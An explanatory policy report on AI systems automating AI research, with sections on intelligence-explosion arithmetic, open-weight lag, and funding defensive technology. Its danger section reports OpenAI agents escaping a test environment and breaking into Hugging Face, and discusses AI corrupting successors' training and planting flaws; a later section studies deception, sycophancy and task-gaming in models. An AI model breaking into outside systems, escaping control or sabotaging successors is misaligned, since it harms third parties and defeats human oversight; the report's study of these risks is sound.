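# Policy responses to automated AI research: defensive AI, faster institutions and human oversight requirements

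## Automated AI research and the three policy responses

AI research automation is the use of AI systems to build and improve AI, including by writing code, running experiments and choosing what to try next. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and a few other frontier companies (those developing the most capable AI models) now use their own models for a large share of this work. The idea goes back at least to 1964, when the early computer scientist I. J. Good predicted that the first machine smarter than people would start an "intelligence explosion". Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, use the term for an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. Nobody has observed one, and experts disagree about whether one will happen.

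Policymakers can respond in at least three ways. They can use AI to build defences against dangerous capabilities before those capabilities spread. They can make public institutions react faster. Or they can pass a human oversight requirement, a legal duty to keep people able to understand, approve and stop automated AI research. Each measure addresses a different part of the problem, depending on what work AI has taken over so far.

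### How companies make a frontier model

Work on a frontier model starts when researchers think of changes that might improve it, such as a different mix of training data or a new training procedure. Engineers turn each idea into code and try it on small models first, because a trial at full size costs too much. The changes that work go into a training run, in which a very large number of chips adjust the model's internal numbers until it predicts its training data well. A run can take three months or more. The company then trains the model further for particular skills, evaluates its abilities and behavior, and often uses it inside the company before releasing it to the public, which is called internal deployment. One of the first uses of a new model is to help build the next one.

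*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) arranges these tasks as a ladder, with software and hardware engineering at the bottom, followed by conducting experiments, coming up with ideas, and finally strategy and leadership. AI's progress has roughly followed this order.

In engineering, AI models write and debug code and produce material for training other models. One employee of a frontier company told Toner and colleagues that he had used internal AI tools to generate about a thousand practice environments for future models, far more than he could have built himself. AI models also grade answers and filter training data at a scale no human staff could match.

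The clearest numbers on experiments come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible without breaking it. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3 times in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the comparison between models is more informative than the 52-times figure alone.

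There is less evidence about whether models can come up with good research ideas. Anthropic took 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and showed models the work up to that point. Another copy of Claude then judged whether the model or the human had proposed the better next step. The best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, but choosing moments when the human had gone astray favored the models. On 127 other moments, when the researcher's move was already strong, the models won only about 20% of the time. Anthropic concludes that large gaps remain in choosing goals, which makes up most of the top rung.

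### Assistance, delegation and full automation

"AI does the research" can describe very different arrangements. In the mildest, a person does the work and an AI system speeds up part of it. Toner and colleagues cite Anthropic's security engineers, who still run the investigation during an incident but feed error traces to the company's coding tool. Problems that used to take 10 to 15 minutes of manual scanning are solved about three times as quickly.

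Delegation under supervision begins when a person sets the goal and checks the result, and the system does most of the work in between. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The researchers measured success by how much of the gap was closed between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97%, using a total of 800 agent-hours and about $18,000 of computing, and they designed every experiment themselves. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not carry over cleanly to production-size models.

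Under full automation, an AI system would find a problem, decide what work was needed, develop and test a solution, and deploy it without human involvement. No company claims to have reached this in frontier research. In the closest example, which is small in scale, an automated pipeline generated research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, where standards can be somewhat lower than in the main programme. Chan and colleagues call the pipeline an early proof of concept. At full scale, a model would design and train its own successor, which would then do the same. This loop is called recursive self-improvement, though researchers also use the term more loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), also covers systems that only revise their own outputs or train on data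 they have generated, so a headline about "self-improving AI" may refer to something quite ordinary.

### What the companies report about themselves

Anthropic has published the most data on automated AI research. Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. The typical engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure only quantity. In a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about 4 times as much with AI as they would without it. Anthropic thinks this estimate is also too high.

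Code share is a poor measure of who is running the research, and in September 2026 Anthropic tried to measure that directly. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the method. The company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and rated the work on a scale by Epoch AI, a non-profit that tracks the technology. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of its AI research and development at that level in August, up from under 1% in February. More than 90% of the work, including that 26%, was at AL3 or higher. At AL3, AI does large portions of the work under close direction. None of the work reached AL5. About 30,000 agents were at work at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform.

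In its September 2026 post *Research acceleration*, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had reached an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks lasting a few days under human direction. Toner and colleagues record that its next target is a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Systems at the intern level still have odd gaps in ability, and Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

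The companies report all of these figures themselves, choose what to count, and have reasons to look fast when courting investors. The evidence behind their safety judgements can also be slight. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the company based this judgement mainly on a survey of 16 staff members; the model had already maxed out most of the relevant tests.

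Outside assessments are consistent with the companies' claim that people still set the direction of research. In October, Sarma, Steratore and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors (*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, 2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reached a similar view of Anthropic after seeing internal data, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). RAND's finding covers only disclosed systems, and frontier companies do not report systematically on the share of research they have automated, the computing power they give to AI-directed experiments, or how much of a model's improvement comes from AI systems' ideas.

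### Where experts agree and where they split

The ladder of tasks comes from a closed-door workshop that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, held in July 2025 with people from frontier companies, government, universities and civil society. Participants agreed that companies already use their best models to build better ones. They disagreed widely about how likely an intelligence explosion is, but broadly agreed that it is possible and warrants preparation now.

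Toner and colleagues trace that disagreement to different views of how research works. In one view, automation first raises productivity by perhaps 20%, then multiplies it by 10, then by 100, as faster research at each stage removes the next bottleneck. A second view assumes the same automation, but each advance contributes too little to sustain the next, and progress flattens out. Others invoked Amdahl's law, the rule from computer science that the parts of a process that haven't been sped up limit the speed of the whole. On that view, AI may write all the code while people still devise the research programmes, and progress stays at a pace people can manage. In the last view, researchers keep discovering new kinds of work that AI cannot yet do, so they remain central even if progress is rapid.

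The workshop also concluded that new data might not settle the matter, because each side can explain away the other's evidence. The 2026 figures support this conclusion. Believers in the multiplier expected a jump in AI-written code like the one from a few percent to over 80%. But Anthropic also reports that human code review has become a new bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts. The 26% figure is evidence against the view that automation would be limited to writing code. It does not show that the top level is within reach, because a person still decides what to ask for at AL4.

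Participants also disagreed about whether a system able to do AI research would be good at most other things. Some thought it obviously would be. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data, or slow trial and error, in each new field. If the second group is right, large effects elsewhere will lag behind automation inside the companies, and governments could use that time.

The participants wanted better information about automation, but they disagreed about whether companies should have to provide it and whether it should go to the public or only to government. Strict disclosure rules could give company lawyers more say and discourage the informal sharing that some participants with government experience valued.

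### Three dangers

Chan and colleagues wrote the fullest recent statement of what could go wrong. The 22 authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, but also Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, whose employers are automating AI research.

One worry is that AI capabilities will advance faster than society can steer them and adapt. Cyberattacks, biological threats and job losses would arrive sooner and closer together, and defences would not all speed up equally. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture and administer vaccines.

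Another danger is that humans lose oversight and control. People who no longer do the research lose the chance to notice faults and the expertise to recognise them. Using AI systems as overseers remains an unsolved problem. A system with goals its makers did not intend could corrupt the training of its successors or escape its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Sarma and colleagues add that an outside attacker could compromise a research agent, which has insider-level access to a company's code, data and models, and use it to subtly influence future systems.

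The remaining danger is political, because checks between states, companies and branches of government work only while no party can plan and act far more effectively than the others. A state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and rivals who expected this might strike first. Inside a country, a leader who had automated key state functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize power.

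Chan and colleagues do not present any of this as certain. AI could become superhuman in mathematics or hacking long before it becomes generally superhuman, and physical experiments, supply chains and regulation would still take time. AI might also speed up safety research. Participants in the CSET workshop had independently raised the concerns about lost time and lost oversight. They discussed concentrated power more briefly, as a consequence of companies keeping their best models to themselves.

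### What each response covers

Defensive AI, meaning AI used to prevent, detect or limit harm, mainly addresses the danger that AI capabilities advance faster than society can adapt. It can also help check power if citizens and civil society get tools good enough to detect and contest unlawful uses of AI, as Chan and colleagues recommend. It does very little for oversight inside AI companies, because a company whose software had no known vulnerabilities could still miss a flaw that its own agents had planted in the next model.

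Faster institutions also address the same need for time. Chan and colleagues suggest writing emergency plans in advance and using AI carefully in government work. But an agency that can act within a day still has to find out what happened in the laboratory, so speed alone does not restore oversight. Using AI to speed up a ministry may even do harm where power is concerned, because it also reduces the number of officials who could refuse an order. Governments would therefore need safeguards on their use of AI.

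Only a human oversight requirement directly addresses the loss of oversight. It might, for example, forbid a company to scale up its automated research until a named person or body has agreed. Requiring approval would also slow research at companies within the law's reach, giving everyone else some time, but it would do nothing about dangerous models already in circulation. Its effect on power depends on who gives the approval. Outside supervision would check a company's leadership, but Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one.

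The argument for requiring human oversight starts from competition. Toner and colleagues expect it to push companies to automate as fast as they can, even where they dislike the consequences. A company that voluntarily keeps people in the loop accepts the review bottleneck that Anthropic describes, while its rivals may not. The obvious drawback of a universal requirement is that it would impose this bottleneck on every company.

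Several public bodies would have a role in these policy responses. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, evaluates AI models and runs voluntary technical partnerships with companies. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) evaluates frontier models for the British government. The European Commission publishes the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. California's legislature passed SB 53, a transparency law for frontier AI companies that also protects their whistleblowers. Toner and colleagues found that the European code and the Californian law reveal little about how far companies have automated their research, and that the EU's AI Act may not apply to internal deployment outside the EU.

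## How faster AI progress shortens the time to respond

A law that takes two years to write and pass will still take two years if AI improves faster, but the models will have advanced further by the time it applies. How much further depends on whether automated research speeds itself up. The time available for building defences also depends on how quickly other developers catch up with the leading companies.

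### The feedback loop

Recursive self-improvement could add the equivalent of a very large number of researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has the capacity to process about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that models read and write). On one benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so OpenAI's chips could support the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power to run than today's systems.

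Twenty million researchers would not make progress thousands of times faster, because they would duplicate each other's work and the easy ideas would be found first. Economists measure this with the returns to research effort, or r. Ho and Whitfill (2025) explain in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that r is 1 if doubling the research effort doubles the efficiency of AI software, and 2 if it quadruples the efficiency.

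Once AI does all the research, better software also increases research effort, so r determines how the pace of progress changes. If r is below 1, each improvement adds too little effort to overcome the harder problems that remain, and progress slows. If r is exactly 1, the added effort offsets the growing difficulty, and progress continues at a steady rate. If r is above 1, progress accelerates for as long as r stays above 1.

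The supplement to Chan and colleagues' paper starts from a formula that economists use for innovation in general:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how progress depends on effort. Twice as many researchers make twice as much progress if λ is 1, but less than twice as much if λ is below 1, because they get in each other's way. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the software improves.

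Under full automation, the researchers are copies of the software, so E grows in proportion to A. Replacing E with a constant times A, and dividing both sides by A, gives the growth rate:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = c\,A^{\lambda-\beta}$$

The growth rate rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1.

Ho and Whitfill estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. Averaging across the three fields, Chan and colleagues get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. The difference is 0.39, so each doubling of software quality multiplies the growth rate by 2 to the power of 0.39, or about 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the recent doubling time for the efficiency of training software.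 The second then takes 3.4 months and the third 2.6. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as today, and what now takes a year takes about five weeks.

If the series continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 19 months. That is impossible because researchers must solve some problems one after another and chips can run only so fast. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the formula breaks down at the extreme, and their tenfold result, at 17 months, comes only about two months before the 19-month limit. That result is better read as an illustration of how quickly such a loop could run than as a forecast.

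The loop would probably not run out of possible improvements that early. The research group Forethought, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, estimates that software efficiency could rise by 6 to 16 factors of ten after full automation, and nine doublings amount to fewer than three factors of ten.

### What could slow it down

The estimates of r are very uncertain. For language models, Ho and Whitfill's 90% range runs from about 1.07 to 3.21, but the ranges for the other two fields extend down to 0.73 and 0.38. They measured research effort by counting published papers, which misses ideas borrowed from other fields, such as the computer vision work that inspired a technique in the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. They also tried a method based on the growth of OpenAI's staff and computing budget. Using its central figures, r comes out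 just under 1.

The estimates may be too high or too low. Computing power grew rapidly over the years the data cover, so some of the gains attributed to software may have come from bigger computers. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training run. They also treat a more capable system as equivalent to more researchers, which could make them too low, because one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre researchers could.

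Limited computing power is the most serious obstacle, because researchers need chips to test ideas and a software loop adds researchers without adding chips. Ho and Whitfill estimate that about two-thirds of research spending at AI companies goes on computing. In a simple model where extra researchers can partly make up for missing chips, this share cuts every estimate of r to a third, putting them all below 1. With this correction, λ in the formula above falls to about 0.47 and progress slows, with successive doublings taking 4.5, 6.6 and 9.6 months.

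A software-driven explosion is therefore possible only if thinking can substitute well for experiments, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) show in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. Chan and colleagues interpret the limited data to mean that there will be no explosion if experiments need proportionally more computing as frontier training runs grow. Nobody knows whether they do. Small experiments already predict a good deal about large runs, but some ideas, including the Transformer, show most of their advantage only at large scale.

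A shortage of chips could also stop an intelligence explosion while still allowing fast progress. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a standard formula for inputs that cannot fully replace each other. With one plausible setting, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would still make software progress about 30 times faster, so lawmakers could still have little time to respond.

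Training data could also run short. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that after 2028 the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress. In mathematics and coding, models now learn from their own attempts, because a computer can check the answers. The same method suits AI research, since an agent can make a change and measure whether it helped. Biology depends more on slow and expensive experiments, so progress there may speed up much less.

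There is less evidence on the other two obstacles. In one theoretical model that Chan and colleagues cite, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could cause an explosion even if some tasks resist automation, but there are no data on which tasks will. There is also no direct evidence on how much long training runs would slow progress. At ten times today's pace, a three-month run would span what is now 30 months of progress. Companies would have to shorten their runs drastically or keep improving models they had already trained, and it is unclear how far either approach can go.

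So far, the acceleration is hard to see in general capabilities. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, reported in 2026 that Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a faster trend, while Epoch AI's independent index showed no recent speed-up as of August. Chan and colleagues think that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level that would set off an explosion in AI progress, but that newer systems are probably getting close.

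### The arithmetic for a two-year rule

Governments don't need to settle the value of r to see the problem. If progress runs at s times today's pace, a rule that takes T months arrives after s × T months' worth of today's progress. For a rule that takes 24 months:

| Pace of progress (s) | Today's progress before the rule applies | Time the rule could take to arrive after only 24 months' worth |
|---|---|---|
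| 1 (today's pace) | 24 months' worth | 24 months |
| 2 | 48 months' worth | 12 months |
| 10 | 240 months' worth (20 years) | 2.4 months |

The table assumes a constant pace. In Chan and colleagues' example, the pace climbs gradually, and the nine doublings take 17 months instead of the roughly 40 they would take at today's rate. A rule begun on the day of full automation and finished 17 months later would come after about 40 months' worth of progress at today's rate. Only about a quarter of that progress happens in the first half of the period, so a delay of a few months is far more harmful near the end than at the start. Preparing before the acceleration avoids the problem altogether, which is why Chan and colleagues want governments to agree on measures in advance and activate them when evidence shows they are needed.

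These are months of software progress, and harm does not necessarily increase at the same rate. For instance, an attack that requires laboratory work still takes at least as long as that work.

### The response window

Defenders have to put defences in place during the response window, which is the time between the first appearance of a dangerous capability and its wide availability. Researchers usually estimate the window's length by comparing closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and strip of safeguards.

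Epoch AI found that, on its general capability index, the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It had earlier estimated the lag at three months. The gap looks wider for hacking skills. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a lag of six to seven months for GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model which now has a successor. The model matched closed models released four months earlier on 70 short hacking tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models in general are about eight months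 behind the frontier.

Part of the disagreement comes from the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would bring Epoch's four months close to IFP's eight. The post also notes that outside companies may run open models badly, which would make the gap look too large. The latest jump in hacking ability may also be harder to copy. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, a joint test by UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the leading American models. The evidence does not support an estimate much more precise than four to eight months, a range that AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also gives from outside data.

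Claude Mythos Preview appeared in April 2026, and IFP expects Chinese organisations to have widely usable models of similar ability by the end of the year. When IFP published this forecast, only about four months remained to respond.

If the frontier speeds up, the effect on the window for responding depends on how much the followers speed up. Suppose they are eight months behind today. If they speed up by the same factor as the frontier, they still have eight months' worth of today's progress to make up, but they cover it faster. The window shrinks to four months at twice today's pace, and to about 24 days at ten times today's pace.

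If the followers stay at today's pace, the window for responding gets longer. A capability that appears just as the frontier speeds up still takes eight months to reach them. After a year at double speed, the leaders have extended their lead by 12 months of progress at today's pace, so a capability that appears then takes 20 months to reach the followers. But new dangerous capabilities would also arrive twice as often, and defenders would have to deal with several at once.

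Followers can speed up by training on the outputs of leading models, stealing the models themselves, or automating their own research. Their main handicap is computing power, where IFP puts the American advantage over China at about ten to one. Defenders therefore also have a stake in the dispute over how much AI research depends on computing power. If it depends heavily, the feedback loop from automated research is weaker and followers with fewer chips tend to stay behind. Otherwise the loop is stronger and followers can run it too, so defenders would tend to have the least time to respond when progress is fastest.

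Outside defenders may have less time to prepare than estimated, because the estimates compare release dates and developers often deploy models internally before releasing them. During that period, outside defenders can't prepare for a capability they don't know exists.

### Adapting in time

Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, describe what a society has to do with this time. They separate measures that change what AI can do or who can get it from adaptation, which reduces the harm once a capability has spread. Adaptation is a cycle of three steps:

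1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Find possible responses and judge which would work.
3. Carry out the best ones and measure their effect, then start again.

"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" defines resilience as the capacity to keep assessing AI risks, choosing responses and carrying them out. The responses can avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. For example, if a criminal uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into revealing passwords, the company can avoid some attacks by making staff contact details harder to find. It can defend against others by training staff to spot the emails and restricting access to sensitive files, and it can reduce the damage by planting false documents so that stolen ones are worth less.

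In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner similarly argues that governments should make the most of response windows, which she calls "adaptation buffers". She considers trying to keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands indefinitely unrealistic and potentially authoritarian. The notes to *Helen Toner*, an interview with her on The Cognitive Revolution, define adaptation buffers as the time between the first demonstration of a capability and wide access to it. Falling costs support her argument. Bernardi and colleagues note that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computing in 2020, and that two years later another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the price.

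Faster progress is a problem for both proposals because a full cycle has to be completed within the buffer. AI could speed up the search for risks and responses, but it would help less with the final step, which takes money, working institutions and often a change in people's habits. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI may create problems faster than society can respond, and that some of the damage may be irreversible. If followers keep up with a frontier moving at twice today's pace, a defence that takes a year to build would be ready eight months after the four-month window closed.

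The best response is to start preparing defences before the capability exists. The US government research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI that finds software flaws to become widely available. Defenders who have already designed and paid for a measure can use the buffer to install it. Starting early requires either a good forecast or a defence that is useful against many threats, and it gets harder as capabilities arrive closer together.

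Adaptation buffers also don't help when the harm begins inside the company that built the model. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on unreleased models, so there was no gradual spread during which others could prepare.

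## Steering money, computing power and access toward defence

A defence that has to be ready before the threat appears needs support before it has many customers. Governments and charities can provide money, computing power or early access to new models. Such policies aim to speed up protective technologies relative to dangerous ones, an approach called differential technological development.

### From differential development to d/acc

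*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a demanding version of the idea, which is to delay advanced AI, advanced nanotechnology and synthetic biology while investing in AI safety and biosafety. The essay concedes that the world may not be able to coordinate this. A delay works only if nearly every developer complies, whereas a single funder can start building defences alone.

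In *d/acc* (2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, calls for "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". He wants people to build technologies that make defence easier without giving more power to central authorities. His examples include air filters, wastewater monitoring for new viruses, and vaccines that any modern medical facility could make from open instructions. He links defence to decentralisation because he thinks free societies do best when defending is easy. Where attacking is easier than defending, he expects a period of general conflict and then rule by the strongest.

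Buterin defends each part of the name by describing what goes wrong without it. Spreading technology widely while ignoring defence exposes everyone to catastrophe, or to a "protector" who takes over permanently. Centrally controlled defence fails when the central authority is itself the source of the danger. Trying to slow all technology down is unstable, because whoever cheats gets ahead. The idea has already influenced investors. The incubator Entrepreneur First launched a startup programme inspired by his original essay, according to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that interviewed him.

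Buterin, the best-known advocate of defensive acceleration, would not rely on it alone if time were short. The criticism he found most compelling came from the AI safety community, which argued that society could build all these defences if it had half a century, but that superintelligence might be only six years away, so governments also had to slow down the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability, mainly for the users of AI. He would also consider making the owners of equipment liable if an AI system hijacks it, which would give them a reason to secure it. If liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90–99% for a year or two at a critical moment.

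### Six ways to pay for defence

Chan and colleagues list tax incentives, allocations of computing power, advance market commitments and prizes as ways to steer AI development, but give no evidence on how well any of them works. The details below come mostly from IFP, and most of the evidence comes from outside AI safety.

With **early access**, a company lets selected defenders use a new model before everyone else, so they can find and fix weaknesses while attackers have only older models. The US government has a 30-day early access programme, but that is short compared with a response window of four to eight months, and it helps only defenders who can act on their findings that quickly. IFP expects this kind of advance repair to be much harder in biology than in software. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) adds that the method depends on how far the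 leading models are ahead of those that have already spread. If a technology strongly favours attackers, defenders may lose even with better models and more of them.

Compute grants, which give recipients free chips or free use of a model, now provide labor as well as computing power. The Claude agents in the April safety experiment cost about $22 an hour each, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), so a $1 million grant would pay for about 45,000 agent-hours. Grants also help people who need the hardware itself, since one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars and a full rack more than $3 million. But a grant does not supply people to check the agents' work. And if a frontier company receives chips for safety research, it can move its own chips from that research to other work, so the total amount of safety research may hardly change.

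A prize pays whoever achieves a result the funder has described, so failed attempts cost the funder nothing. IFP recommends prizes for problems with a clear goal and no obvious best team. It cites ZPrize, an industry-funded competition to speed up a type of cryptography that can prove a claim without revealing the underlying data. ZPrize paid out over $4 million. Average speedups ranged from 2.3 to 11.3 times, and one category reached 150 times. However, speed is easy to measure, and many safety problems have no such clear test of success. Entrants also have to cover their own costs until they win, which excludes teams without money or hardware unless the organisers provide both.

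In an **advance purchase commitment**, a buyer promises to purchase a product that does not exist yet, provided it meets a specification. The developer can then use the promise to raise money. IFP wants the US government to make such commitments for broad-spectrum antivirals. A $2.5 billion Department of Energy programme is a partial precedent. The department acts as a guaranteed customer for power lines that might otherwise be uneconomical, and the programme has supported nearly 1,000 miles of them. With AI, the buyer would have to specify a defence against a threat that may have changed by the time the product is ready. The promise also doesn't help a developer who doubts that the next government will keep it.

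With tax incentives, the government gives up some revenue when companies spend money on qualifying defensive research. No official has to choose between projects, so one law can reach a whole industry. But the law has to define "defensive research", which gives every company a reason to describe its ordinary research that way. An ordinary tax deduction is also worth little to non-profits and unprofitable startups.

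Under a **direct public contract**, an agency decides what it needs and pays an organisation to do it. IFP proposes letting CAISI contract with frontier companies to subsidise computing power for their safety teams or to strengthen their monitoring of AI agents. Contracts can fund open-ended work that would not win a prize, but the agency must be able to tell good work from bad. IFP considers 184 staff and $84 million a year the minimum for CAISI. An agency also has a conflict of interest if it evaluates a company's models while depending on that company as a contractor.

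### IFP's proposal: thresholds and reallocation

All six instruments add resources from outside the frontier companies, which already have far more. IFP notes that the leading companies use more computing power to develop their next models than to serve the public. In August 2026, after employees of these companies had called for the capacity to "pace" automated AI research, IFP proposed a definition of pacing that would redirect the companies' resources.

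Under one proposal, the government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and set thresholds for them. If an activity crossed its threshold, the government would give companies incentives to move staff and computing power away from it. Some of these resources would go toward using existing AI more widely, including in new applications. The rest would go to research that makes further automation safer, either by improving the models or by making society more resilient.

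IFP gives examples of possible thresholds, though it does not propose adopting them:

- **Speed:** models improve by more than a set amount in a given time.
- **Cyber:** an AI system finds an efficient way to break a major encryption system.
- **Biology:** someone uses an AI system to design and make an effective biological weapon that costs less than a set amount to produce.
- **Misalignment** (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend): one or more incidents cause a set amount of harm.

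These thresholds would give very different amounts of warning. The speed threshold could be crossed before any harm occurred, but the misalignment threshold could be crossed only after harm had occurred. The response window would already be open by the time the cyber threshold was crossed.

Crossing a threshold would "trigger consideration" of reallocation, but would not cause it automatically. CAISI would have written guidelines in advance, with input from companies and outside experts, on how to reassign researchers and chips and keep the companies commercially viable. IFP does not claim that current automation justifies using these guidelines. It also expects that AI could still improve much faster than today under pacing, as long as a jump like Claude Mythos did not come every day.

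For the preparatory work, IFP sets five criteria. A policy should:

1. target only AI development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm;
2. slow the spread of existing AI as little as possible, and ideally speed it up;
3. cost little, or bring clear benefits, even if automated research turns out not to be dangerous;
4. avoid putting more cautious companies and countries at a systematic disadvantage;
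5. avoid creating a regulatory apparatus that someone is likely to misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies.

Most spending on defence passes this test easily. Secure software is useful whatever happens to AI research, and IFP points out that better resilience would also raise the level of risk at which pacing becomes necessary. It argues that the US government would not have needed to restrict the deployment of Claude Mythos if important computer systems had been secure.

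Reallocation itself fits the criteria less well. If it is voluntary, companies that comply fall behind those that don't, which conflicts with the fourth criterion. If a government can compel it, the fifth becomes a concern. A rule that allows a certain type of training only when it makes models safer also "may be impossible to verify in principle", a problem IFP mentions only in a footnote. Checking whether chips are training a model or serving customers looks easier, so companies could be held to the "wider use" half of the bargain more readily than to the safety half. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, a shorter version by the same team, Fist, Khan and colleagues say they are not certain that the benefits of pacing outweigh its downsides.

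### Automated safety research

Moving computing power to safety research is worthwhile only if the research can use it. Experienced safety researchers are scarce, so this depends largely on whether AI agents can do the work. The most detailed test so far is *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), an Anthropic study published in August.

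Researchers chose ten kinds of misbehaviour in AI models, including deception, flattering users by agreeing with their mistakes, leaking private information and gaming a task instead of doing it. For each kind, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to fix a small open-weight model. An agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an AI monitor. If the monitor approved, the agent trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, received a score and shared the result with the other agents. The agents repeated this process for up to 48 hours. They could not train the small model to imitate a stronger one.

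The score measured how much of the distance to perfect behavior a method covered on each test:

$$\text{gap closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{original score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{original score}}$$

The researchers combined the results of three to five tests using the geometric mean, which multiplies them and then takes the root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on two tests and none of it on a third would have an ordinary average of 60% but a geometric mean of zero, so agents had to improve on every test. The researchers also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, and they kept one further safety test hidden from the agents.

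Anthropic reports that the agents made progress on all ten failures, closing between 26% and 96% of the gap. The top method for each failure also beat the original model on the hidden test, and the methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The best method from the April experiment had not carried over to a production model.

The agents' advantage over people is less impressive than it looks, because the people could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Twenty-eight researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the average human proposal closed 20%, but the agents'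 best method was only 20% better than the best human one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. They see a division of labor in which people choose the tests, agents search for methods and people refine what the agents find.

Each agent used about $4 of model time per hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour. The agents did no better when they started from a human idea, so a funder could expand this kind of search without recruiting many more experts.

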